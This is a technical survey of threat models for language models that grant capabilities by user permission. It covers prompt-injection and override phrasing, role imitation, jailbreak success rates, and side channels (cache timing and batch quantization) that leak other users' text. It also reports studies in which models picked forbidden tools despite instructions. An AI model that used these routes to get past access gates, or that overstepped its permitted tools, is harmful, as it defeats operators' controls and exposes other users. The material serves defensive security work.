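# Threat model for authorization-gated language models: request text, imitated roles, malformed metadata, mixed batches and stale caches

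## Background: language models that give different users different capabilities

An authorization-gated language model has capabilities that depend on a permission attached to each request. Two people can send identical words to the same deployment and receive different help because the operator has authorized only one of them for a restricted kind of work. The operator's services determine this permission from account records, and nothing typed into the conversation should change it. In security writing, a principal is the user, account or program whose authority backs a request.

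Such a gate is useful only if it holds against people who try to get past it, and a threat model defines what those people can and cannot do. The fullest one for this kind of system is in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers. Their attacker can send any request but has no access to the operator's software, machines or model weights (the numbers set by training). Any way past the gate must therefore come from how the system handles an ordinary request.

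### Why one deployment serves unequal users

Cybersecurity is the clearest example. A hospital's security team needs to find flaws in its own systems and check whether an intruder could use them, and a criminal gang needs the same skills. AI laboratories call such work dual-use. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata observe in *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) that if a deployment has one setting for everybody, whatever it denies to an anonymous visitor it also denies to a vetted defender. Computer security faced the same problem earlier. Since the 1970s, the theory of protection has attached rights to principals, so that an administrator can grant or revoke a right for one principal without affecting the others.

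A provider could also give each class of user a separate model. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, consider this approach inefficient and costly, and Vanagas and colleagues attribute this to the work of training, evaluating and maintaining each model. A model reserved for a few hundred vetted users may also leave expensive hardware idle for much of the day.

Both leading American laboratories now sell access in tiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1, the general release, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted individuals and organizations. At launch on 1 September, it relaxed safeguards for the life sciences, with cybersecurity to follow. On 6 October, Anthropic's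 *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a verification program for security professionals with three access tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Permissions can also belong to a product, as with Claude Security, a tool powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans code for vulnerabilities, suggests patches and is available to every enterprise customer.

OpenAI similarly limits who can use some capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. It is reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers at first and will later widen access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The testers include the United States government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Everybody else gets a version that will review code for security and write patches but will refuse to produce a proof-of-concept exploit, a working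 demonstration of an attack (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer on a hospital's security team wants to ask a model whether a newly reported flaw in the hospital's web server is exploitable. When she logs in, an identity service, the software that checks passwords and security keys, matches her to an account. Sensitive tiers have further checks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations, along with a requirement for hardware security keys on individual accounts from 1 September 2026.

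Her request then reaches a gateway, the operator's front server, which attaches metadata (data about the request, not its content), such as her account number, her organization and the programs that have approved her. This is trusted metadata as long as only the operator's services can write it. Code called the resolver then converts the metadata into the authorization bit τ, which is 1 for allow and 0 for deny.

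Chat models sort text into roles. The system role carries the operator's instructions, the user role carries what the engineer typed, the assistant role carries the model's earlier replies, and many systems have another role for the results of tools. The server joins all of these into one sequence, with special markers to show where each role begins. The model receives only this sequence, although the roles look separate on the screen, and only its training makes it give the system role more weight than the user role.

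Software next cuts the stream into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

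The server seldom processes the engineer's request alone. Graphics processors reach full speed only when they do the same arithmetic on many inputs at once, so the server groups requests from different users into a batch, with one row for each request. The model applies the same weights to all the rows and processes them together, layer by layer, without mixing their contents. If the rows have different permissions, the system has to keep each permission attached to its row throughout the computation.

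A language model generates an answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the server picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Every layer attends to earlier tokens using two vectors for each token. The key is multiplied with a vector from a later token to measure how well the two match, and the value holds the information passed on when they match well. Recomputing these vectors at every step would mostly repeat earlier work, so the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. It may keep the cache after the answer is finished, because the engineer's next message will begin with the same conversation, and some servers reuse a cache across requests that begin with the same text. Cached keys and values in the upper layers depend on everything the lower layers computed, including the output of any restricted module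 that ran there.

Finally, the output leaves the model, and a filter may check it before the engineer reads it. The output may contain a tool call, such as an instruction for another program to run a scan. That program acts outside the model, so Huang and Singh require separate authorization for tools.

### Experts and adapters

An ordinary model uses nearly all its weights to process every token. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward part with many parallel modules, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small trained router multiplies the token's vector h by a table of weights to get one score per expert. The layer runs the experts with the k highest scores, a rule known as top-k, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores.

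Take a layer with four experts, k = 2, and router scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and −0.5. Experts 1 and 3 run. A common recipe, the softmax function, converts their two scores into shares that sum to one, here about 0.60 and 0.40, and the layer's output is

0.60 · E₁(h) + 0.40 · E₃(h).

Experts 2 and 4 do not run for this token, but they may well run for the next one. The next mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts. Routers learn whatever split of tokens lowers the training error. That split is usually less tidy than the name "expert" suggests and need not follow academic subjects, so an operator cannot expect to find a chemistry expert in a finished model and lock it.

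An adapter leaves the finished model in place and adds a small set of weights beside it. In the commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), engineers freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, next to it. Where the layer used to compute Wh it now computes

Wh + BAh,

usually with a constant to scale the second term. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than one per cent of that. Leaving out BAh restores the original layer, so an operator can switch the adapter on for some requests and off for others, provided nobody has merged it into W to save time.

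### Four places for a gate

The easiest gate to implement is an instruction in the prompt. The operator's server writes in the system role that the user has clearance for exploit development, or that the model must refuse such requests, and it can vary the instruction for each principal. But the instruction and the user's text reach the model as tokens in the same stream, and only the model's learned behavior gives the instruction priority.

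Training can put the restriction into the weights instead. A model trained to refuse will refuse all users alike unless it also learns to respond to some signal about the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Trained refusal is a tendency, measured as a rate. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other safeguards would still need to stop the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

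Filters are separate from the model and inspect its inputs, outputs or internal computation. Anthropic uses a two-stage filter for cybersecurity. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass), screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from both stages determine whether to block. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 on most interfaces. Anthropic reports that this makes Fable's results on cyber tasks nearly identical to the older model's.

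The weights are the same on both sides of the filter, so the filter acts as the gate between principals. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, in a test that left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. Anthropic says that jailbreaking its safeguards is extremely difficult, but not impossible, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work.

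OpenAI's Daybreak figures separate the effect of filters from the effect of training. Its evaluation measures how often a model complies with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them with its filters on. Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters for vetted users, complied with 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training that OpenAI offers through a stricter tier called Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Almost all the resistance to these requests therefore came from the model's weights, not its filters. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only the most sensitive requests, so filters may matter far more for everyday defensive work, which is what OpenAI says Blue is for. OpenAI's solution for the sensitive requests was a second model, which did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding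 and reporting vulnerabilities. That model already has a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has released to selected Red customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

A gate can also control which parameters run, which removes part of the model's computation from denied requests. Prompts and filters leave the whole computation available to every request, and trained refusals only steer it. With an adapter, the operator would add its output, BAh, only for authorized requests. Huang and Singh instead add 16 separately trained private experts at each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available mixture-of-experts model, and keep the original modules as public experts. The private experts total about 151 million new weights. A policy mask on the router's scores confines each request to either the public or the private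 pool. Huang and Singh promise that a denied request runs no private expert, but not that the public experts lack the same skill.

### Least-privilege language models

Rauba and colleagues set out the general case for this last kind of gate in January 2026. They apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security, which gives each program or user the minimum access that the task requires. For a language model, they define access as reachable computation, the set of calculations the model can carry out in a forward pass. Lowering a user's privilege makes that set smaller, whereas a refusal changes only the output.

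They divide the control into a monitor, an allocator and an enforcer. The monitor gathers signals s(x) about a request x from the prompt and from metadata. The allocator is a rule φ that turns those signals into a privilege setting, g = φ(s(x)), and may take account of the user's role, the level of risk or the model's uncertainty. The enforcer applies g inside the forward pass, so the model runs with altered weights θ(g) in place of its full weights θ. The highest setting restores θ, so the restriction can be reversed from one request to the next.

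Their own enforcer exploits the same algebra as LoRA, but in order to take capacity away. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product BA of maximum rank r and, at setting g, keeps only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g.

Here B₁ is the first column of B, A₁ is the first row of A, and so on. Because each setting contains all the terms of the settings below it, raising g can only add to what the layer can compute. Removing terms from a model that was never trained with them removed tends to severely degrade its performance, so every training step optimizes the full setting and one random lower setting together.

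The experiments used small models. On a task of checking whether brackets balance, Pythia-1B's accuracy fell as g fell, especially on the hardest examples. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Rauba and colleagues found settings for individual blocks that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, and they report no loss elsewhere. They add that adaptive prompting or further training may bring back suppressed abilities.

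A stricter test by Vanagas and colleagues, who build on the same mechanism, gives more reason for caution. They used one half of each benchmark to search for settings that would suppress hazardous knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, then measured the chosen settings once on the other half. The suppression shrank by half or more, the effect for cybersecurity reversed sign, and settings that had seemed harmless to neighbouring subjects reduced accuracy in them. Selective suppression by rank is still an open research problem. Huang and Singh avoid part of it because they restrict a newly added skill and do not have to find an existing one inside the model.

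The allocator raises a different problem, which matters more for authorization. In one of the schemes that Rauba and colleagues test, the system starts with a low g and increases it whenever the model seems uncertain. This works well for saving privilege on easy requests, but it would be unsafe as an access rule because anyone can write a request that looks hard. Even a monitor that looks for danger is reading text the attacker wrote. Vanagas and colleagues prevent this kind of manipulation by giving each principal a fixed profile, which the gateway ties to identity. An authorization bit drawn only from trusted metadata is the simplest version of the same approach.

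### Five points of attack on the path

Huang and Singh name five openings for an attacker who can only send requests, and each has its place on the route that the hospital engineer's question took:

- At the resolver, authorization metadata may be missing or malformed, and careless code may read the gap as permission.
- In the text of the request, the attacker can claim a clearance or order the model to ignore its restrictions.
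- Where the server joins the chat roles into one stream, the attacker can make user text look like a message from the system or from an administrator.
- In the batch, a denied request runs beside authorized ones, and a permission applied to the wrong row would lend it their access.
- In the KV cache, results computed under an earlier authorization may still be there when a denied request arrives to reuse them.

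## What the attacker can do and what the gate promises

Huang and Singh assume the attacker has the same access as an ordinary customer, and can try all five routes of attack and use each reply to adapt the next request. The attacker cannot directly see bad metadata, a mixed batch or a stale cache, but can keep sending requests until one encounters such a fault.

The attacker cannot reach the policy object (the trusted record that supplies the permission), the model's weights, the inference program or the host computer. Anyone who could edit the policy object could grant themselves access, and anyone who stole the weights could run the private experts on their own hardware. The threat model therefore excludes dishonest employees, intruders in the operator's network, and failures in the components the operator must trust.

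Vanagas and colleagues also allow query access only. Users see outputs under their own settings but cannot change those settings or the weights. The analysis assumes that the gateway has identified each user correctly, so it does not cover bad metadata, mixed batches or stale caches. It does let users form a coalition and share their outputs, which Huang and Singh exclude from their guarantee. Vanagas and colleagues measure success as average accuracy over a declared set of questions. A real attacker would look for the wording that works best, but they leave that worst case as an open problem. Huang and Singh's main promise covers every possible wording, but it concerns only which modules run, not how good the answers are.

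### Three separate claims

Huang and Singh call their main security claim module non-participation. Let T be the record of everything that happens when the model processes a request x with authorization bit τ. Let Exec(T) be the set of modules that ran, and let E_priv be the set of private experts. The claim is

τ = 0 ⟹ Exec(T) ∩ E_priv = ∅.

A denied request runs no private expert. The policy mask enforces this by adding 0 to the router score of each expert in the permitted pool and −∞ to the scores of all others before the layer picks the k highest.

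Suppose a layer has three public experts with scores of 2.1, 0.3 and 1.7, two private experts with scores of 6.0 and 4.2, and runs the two experts with the highest scores (k = 2). With no mask, both private experts would run. For a denied request, the mask sets their scores to −∞, so the first and third public experts run instead. A finite penalty would be weaker. Subtracting 3 from the private scores, for example, would leave them at 3.0 and 1.2, and one private expert would still run. An attacker can influence router scores through the wording of a request, but no wording can raise a score of −∞. As long as the trusted components work, private experts therefore never run for a denied request, and an auditor can check this by counting the private modules that ran.

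The next claim, training isolation, concerns how the operator made the private experts. Let Θ_opt be the set of weights that the optimizer (the program that adjusts weights during training) receives. For every public weight θ_pub,

θ_pub ∉ Θ_opt and Δθ_pub = 0.

If training had changed the public experts too, part of the new skill could have ended up in weights that every user's request uses. The training error still depends on the public weights, because the private experts learn from vectors that the rest of the model computes, but the optimizer never adjusts those weights. Huang and Singh trained the private experts for Qwen3-30B-A3B three times, for 2,273 steps each. Every run updated all 32 private experts and left the fingerprint of the public weights, a short code computed from their values, unchanged. These results show which weights the training changed, but not what the public weights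 could already do.

The last claim is empirical. For a declared distribution of tasks D and a scoring rule S,

Δ_D = E[S(x, ALLOW) − S(x, PUBLIC)],

where E is the average over tasks x drawn from D, ALLOW is the model with its private experts switched on, and PUBLIC is the original model. A positive Δ_D means that the private experts help on those tasks.

Module non-participation can hold while Δ_D is zero, because it concerns which modules ran, whereas Δ_D measures scores. Suppose an operator trains private experts to write database queries, and the public experts already write them equally well. Every denied request skips the private experts, but denied users lose nothing. In one of Huang and Singh's control conditions, an authorized user would be worse off than a denied one. With untrained private experts behind the same mask, the model scored 49% on a test where the public model scored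 56%, a difference of −7 points (95% interval −13 to −2).

### What denial withholds

All of the paper's tests concern tool use, where the model must call outside functions correctly. Huang and Singh trained Qwen's private experts on 8,524 examples from ToolMind, a tool-use dataset, and tested them on 100 more that they had kept out of training. An answer counted as correct only if it made exactly the right calls in the right order. A second test used the 75 cases in ToolFailBench, an outside benchmark, that require a tool. A third used CCTU, a set of problems with complicated constraints. Huang and Singh sealed 160 of these problems, fixed every choice of model, scoring and statistics in advance, and opened the set once. They also repeated the ToolMind test on a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with its own private experts.

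| Model and test | Cases | Public model | Private experts on | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ToolMind | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% | +5.0 (1.0 to 10.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% | +21.3 (13.3 to 29.3) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, CCTU (sealed) | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 (−3.8 to 2.5) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ToolMind | 100 | 9.0% | 36.0% | +27.0 (19.0 to 35.0) |

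The first row is weaker evidence than its interval suggests. Only five of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong, all in favor of the private experts. If the experts made no difference, all five changes would still favor them one time in 32. The interval comes from resampling the observed cases, and since none of them got worse, no resample could show a loss. ToolFailBench and DeepSeek give firmer evidence, with 16 and 27 changes respectively, all in favor of the private experts. On the sealed test, three answers improved and four got worse.

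The relevant comparison for a threat model is between an authorized user and a denied one. Huang and Singh made this comparison afterwards, using the same system in both conditions. The gap was 17.3 points (9.3 to 26.7) on ToolFailBench, somewhat below the headline figure, and remained 5 points on ToolMind. Denied requests and the original model should behave alike, but 99 of the 100 ToolFailBench transcripts differed, even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh generated the two sets in separate batches and attribute such differences to numerical and scheduling effects.

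An automatic rule produced the ToolFailBench scores. Three language models also judged the same answers without being told which system had produced them. By their verdicts, the private experts succeeded in 40 of 75 cases and the public model in 26, a gap of 18.7 percentage points (9.3 to 28.0). Their verdicts on success or failure matched the rule's about 80% of the time, and no human checked the labels.

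An ordinary LoRA adapter with nearly the same number of trained weights reached 70.7% on ToolFailBench, so the gain there comes more from the training than from the private experts. Denial withheld a good deal on one Qwen test, a little on another and nothing measurable on the third. None of these tests involves a hazardous skill, so an operator worried about exploit writing would have to measure it directly. Showing that the denied modules never took part would not establish whether the model could still write exploits.

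### What a denied user can still do

A denied user can still use all of the public model's abilities. In Huang and Singh's tests, those included about half of the ToolMind and ToolFailBench tasks. They warn that operators must never present denial as proof that a user cannot extract the underlying skill from the model.

Vanagas and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B for hazardous knowledge using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%. On held-out biology questions, the full model scored 40.1 points above guessing. The setting chosen to suppress biology removed 3.8 of those points, leaving about nine-tenths of the measured knowledge available.

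To test whether the setting had removed knowledge or only hidden it, they also trained a probe to read the right answer from the model's activations. If a setting only blocked the output, the model's accuracy would fall but the probe would still find the answer. On held-out questions, the gap between the model's drop in accuracy and the probe's was 13% of what a pure output filter would produce for biology and 7% for chemistry. The little knowledge that the settings suppressed therefore seems to have been removed, at least as far as a simple linear probe can detect.

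An attacker can also exploit the model's tools. If the public model can call a vulnerability scanner, a denied user can ask it to scan a system, and the scanner will run unless it checks permissions itself.

An authorized user can also copy an answer and send it to a denied user. A gate inside the model cannot stop this, although monitoring and terms of use may discourage it. Module non-participation still holds, because no private expert ran for the denied user.

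### Two users, two restrictions

Vanagas and colleagues treat copying as part of the larger question of what happens when restrictions or users combine. Their model has 84 control points, each of which can be set to one of ten levels, and a user's profile is a list of levels.

Imagine a model with two dials, where 10 is full power. The operator bars Ana from biology by giving her the profile (4, 10) and bars Ben from chemistry with (10, 3). If Ana must also give up chemistry, her new profile is the meet of the two, which takes the lower level on each dial and gives (4, 3). If Ana and Ben share answers, we treat them as having the join, which takes the higher level on each dial. Here the join is (10, 10), the full model, because Ben can ask the model Ana's biology questions and she can ask it his chemistry questions.

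Suppose the operator bars both Ana and Ben from cybersecurity, and Ana's profile suppresses it through the first dial and Ben's through the second. Each profile may pass its own test even though their join is again the full model. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require operators to test the join for any subject forbidden to every member of a coalition. They prove that a coalition does at least as well as its best member on each subject. The test is cautious because people who exchange finished answers may not get everything that a model running at the join could do. With a single authorization bit, the join of 0 and 1 is 1, so one authorized member is enough to give a group access.

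For one user under several restrictions, Vanagas and colleagues prove that security composes if taking computation away never raises accuracy on a forbidden subject D:

c ≼ c′ ⟹ acc_D(c) ≤ acc_D(c′).

Here c ≼ c′ means that profile c is no higher than c′ on any dial, and acc_D is accuracy on D. The meet of two profiles is no higher than either, so under the assumption its accuracy on D cannot exceed the lower of theirs. The assumption is not strictly true. When the researchers turned down one dial at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points. The assumption held more closely at the meets. On held-out questions, no meet lost more than 2.4 points of suppression, and none of these reversals was statistically significant.

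The table gives held-out results for the biology and chemistry profiles. The first four columns show percentage points lost relative to the full model. The neighboring subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant ones are philosophy, history, law and economics. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a ratio above 1 means less fluent output.

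| Profile | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Neighboring subjects | Distant subjects | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology restriction | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry restriction | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Both restrictions (meet) | 6.8 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Two users pooling (join) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.02 |

Combining the restrictions suppressed both hazardous subjects more than either restriction did alone. In 145 of 180 held-out comparisons, the combination suppressed a subject at least as much as the single restriction did. Pooling the profiles removed most of the chemistry suppression. Some restriction remained only because the two profiles happened to turn down two of the same dials. The cybersecurity profile shared no dials with the others, so pooling it with either of them restored the full model exactly. The table also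 shows that the chemistry restriction reduced biology scores as much as the biology restriction did, so the profiles are imprecise.

Combining the restrictions did not preserve usefulness. The meet's perplexity ratio exceeded the limit of 1.10 that Vanagas and colleagues had set. They also prove that there is no general bound on the damage. Suppose the right answer to a harmless question has a margin of 1.0 over the alternatives, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together leave −0.2, so it answers incorrectly. If every question has these margins, accuracy is unchanged under either restriction alone and falls to zero under both.

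Real losses were milder in Qwen3-1.7B, which missed three of 92 questions under two restrictions together that it had answered correctly under each alone. Losses were severe in SmolLM2-1.7B, the other model tested. No single restriction changed its scores in the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1 points. An operator would do better to search for one profile that meets all of a user's restrictions than to stack profiles chosen separately. In 24 Qwen runs, no stacked combination stayed within the fluency limit, but joint searches found profiles that did.

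Huang and Singh's design avoids this damage because a denied request gets the original public experts. But they tested only one private tier, so it is unknown how several tiers would combine.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as response time, that lets an observer infer something the system does not disclose. Huang and Singh name timing, memory and route counts (how often each expert runs) as possible side channels but do not analyze them. A side channel would not let a denied user run a private expert, but it could reveal what authorized users are asking. An attacker can use some of these channels just by sending requests.

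Researchers have studied cache timing most closely. When a request reuses a shared KV cache, the first token of the response arrives sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

What an attacker can learn from this depends on what they already know. vLLM, a widely used serving program, caches text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so reconstructing an unknown block would require searching about 10⁸³ possibilities. But business software often sends the same template with only one field changed, and an attacker who knows the template can check one value for that field with a single request. If the hospital's security team used such a template, an outsider could test whether its engineers had just asked about a particular flaw.

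Commercial services have been exposed to this. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each, they compared 250 response times for prompts that might match a cached prompt with 250 for random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared the cache between unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, so these counts apply only to 2024.

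Later measurements show that the timing signal varies in strength. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and weakens on faster hardware and busy servers. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested a live vLLM server with and without added background traffic. Without added traffic, the cached request was faster in 79% of paired trials. Two background clients reduced that to 63%, and the average gap between cached and uncached times fell from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations.

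Tests on a quiet machine therefore exaggerate the danger, but a busy server doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can wait for a quiet hour or repeat the test. If trials were independent, a majority vote over nine of them would raise accuracy from 63% to about 80%. Repetition is harder in practice because the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache.

Operators can close this channel by giving each user a separate cache. Addagada mixes a secret value for each user into the key the server uses to look up cached text, but this defense has been tested only in simulation. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the cache shared and disguises response times once it detects probing. Huang and Singh's policy tags should also help, since a denied request cannot reuse an authorized user's cache. If the server treats a tag mismatch as an ordinary cache miss, timing should reveal nothing about authorized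 prompts. A tag that recorded only the permission would still let denied users probe one another, so the design also relies on separating caches by request.

Batches can leak through rounding. To save time, many servers round the numbers inside a forward pass to 8 bits, and some choose the size of the rounding step from the data:

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255.

If the server calculates one rounding step for the whole batch, each user's values affect how everyone else's are rounded. Suppose the attacker's values run from −1 to 1. Processed alone, they would have a step of about 0.008. If another user in the batch has a value of 9, the step rises to about 0.039, which slightly changes the attacker's output. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this effect to recover between 99.6% and 100% of another user's tokens. Their attacker knew which model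 was running, shared a batch of two with the victim and could see the probability of the top token. Larger batches and varied hardware would add noise.

At the time of the survey, one of vLLM's 8-bit modes used a single quantization step size for the whole batch by default. With a shared step size, a denied user in a mixed-policy batch might recover an authorized user's text, even if every request ran only the experts it was allowed to run. Calculating a separate step size for each token removes this leak completely.

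The experts a model selects for each token can also reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to guess text from these selections. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages when given selections from all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model. A person who can only send requests does not have this data. But Huang and Singh's system keeps a route log as proof that the gate worked, and anyone who can read the log may be able to reconstruct parts of users' prompts. The risk is probably smaller there because private experts occupy only two layers, though Nuriyev and Kulp did not test a decoder on so few layers.

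In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred expert activity from hardware traces, without any log. They report 99.8% success in inferring private details from health-care prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing replies. Their attacker needs a program running on the same machine or access to the graphics processor's performance counters, and Huang and Singh's attacker has neither.

Timing might also reveal who has access. In the image-generation service described in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), requests took 39.2 seconds on average with one adapter and 23.6 with none. Much of the difference came from loading the adapter and merging its weights, a delay that private experts already in memory would avoid. Users already know whether they have access, so the risk would come from someone watching the network. *Whisper Leak*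 (2025) shows that the size and timing of messages in a streamed answer leak information to such an observer, and that sending at least five tokens at a time removes most of the risk for the models tested. It is still unknown whether private experts add a measurable delay of their own.

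## Attacks through the wording of a request

The attacker controls every word of a request. If those words help to determine the access decision, the attacker can keep rewriting them until the decision changes. Let x be the text of a request, m the trusted metadata, and g the gate's decision, with 1 for allow. If the gate computes g(x), the attacker can search for any x for which g(x) = 1. Rewriting the request has no effect on the decision if the gate computes g(m) instead.

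A low error rate offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If a text-reading gate wrongly allows 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Similar wordings tend to fail together, which slows the attacker, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts.

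A prompt has no separate channel for instructions, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Telephone companies once had a similar problem. Their switches took control signals from the same line that carried the caller's voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

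Developers therefore have to make the authorization decision outside the model. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, advises them not to delegate authorization checks to the model, through the system prompt or otherwise, and to make those checks deterministic and auditable. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the list's 2026 edition renames the entry "hidden context exposure".

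### Ignoring a denial and naming private tools

The simplest attack is to tell the model to ignore the denial. An outsider might write that the hospital has lifted its restrictions and that the model should now answer in full. This can work if the restriction is only an instruction in the prompt. If the restriction is an authorization bit, the resolver sets τ to 0 before the model processes a word, and the outsider's sentence has no effect on τ.

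The attacker can also name the restricted thing directly. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this with a registry of 507 tools for payments, messaging, analytics and other services. Each of 200 tasks pushed a model toward a tool it wasn't permitted to use. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation, and another quarter only implied it. The rest used false claims of rank or a harmless first step that led up to the forbidden operation.

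In one condition, the system prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade all others. Qwen 2.5 7B still chose a forbidden tool in 37% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Llama 3.1 8B in 4%. Naming the operation in the request did not raise these rates. Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 34% of the tasks that named the operation and 58% of those that only implied it, and the other two models' rates were the same in both groups. A filter that searched requests for the names of forbidden tools would therefore miss many of the requests that succeed.

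These rates probably overstate the danger, because Uppala required the models to pick a tool. In a separate test, the models could decline to call a tool, and the test included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. When the prompt listed the permitted tools, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, but Qwen did so in only 35% and Llama in 13%. An operator would have to measure each model separately and again after every update.

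Uppala's alternative is a proxy, a program between the model and the tools that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. The rate of forbidden choices fell to zero for all three models. This follows from the design, since a model that must choose from the list cannot choose a tool missing from it. The proxy checks permission again when a call arrives, because a model may name a tool that was not on the list.

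A denied user gains nothing by typing the name of a private expert, because the router works on vectors of numbers and selects experts by their position in a table. But typing the name of a private tool may get the public experts to write a call to it, so the tool itself has to reject that call, even in a model with private experts.

Huang and Singh included both attacks in their stress test, with eight scenarios that told the model to ignore a denial and eight that used private tool, expert or task names. No private expert ran for a denied request. The result is a useful check for code that mistakenly lets the prompt affect permissions. It provides little evidence of how persuasive the wording was, because the design doesn't use the prompt to decide permissions.

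They also tried the reverse, telling the original model in its prompt that it had authorization, without adding any experts. This did not give the model the skill that the private experts had learned. Its score on ToolMind stayed at 56%, and its score on ToolFailBench rose from 50.7% to 54.7%, a difference small enough to be chance (95% interval −1.3 to 9.3 points).

### Training the model to check permissions

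Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, keep the decision inside the model but train it to work through the permissions before it answers. The operator's software writes the user's permission labels into the system prompt, where the user cannot edit them. It also labels any documents and tools that the model may use. The model must then write out three steps: which labels the request requires, which labels the user holds, and whether they match. With C_req for the required labels and C_user for the user's, the rule is

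allow if C_req ⊆ C_user.

Suppose a user with the label "chemistry" asks a question about biology. The model writes that the question requires the biology label, that the user has only chemistry, and that the two do not match, then refuses. Li and colleagues trained three models on examples where the user had the right labels, the wrong labels, or only a public label that grants nothing. They report rejection rates of nearly 100% across five datasets for both kinds of unauthorized user.

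They then attacked the models with questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Two attacks used hand-written jailbreaks, five used persuasive rewrites by GPT-4o, and one used a program that revised each request based on the model's replies. The table gives the percentage of unauthorized questions that got past the model.

| Model | Wrong label, no attack | Wrong label, worst attack | Public label, no attack | Public label, worst attack |
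|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 6.54 | 9.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
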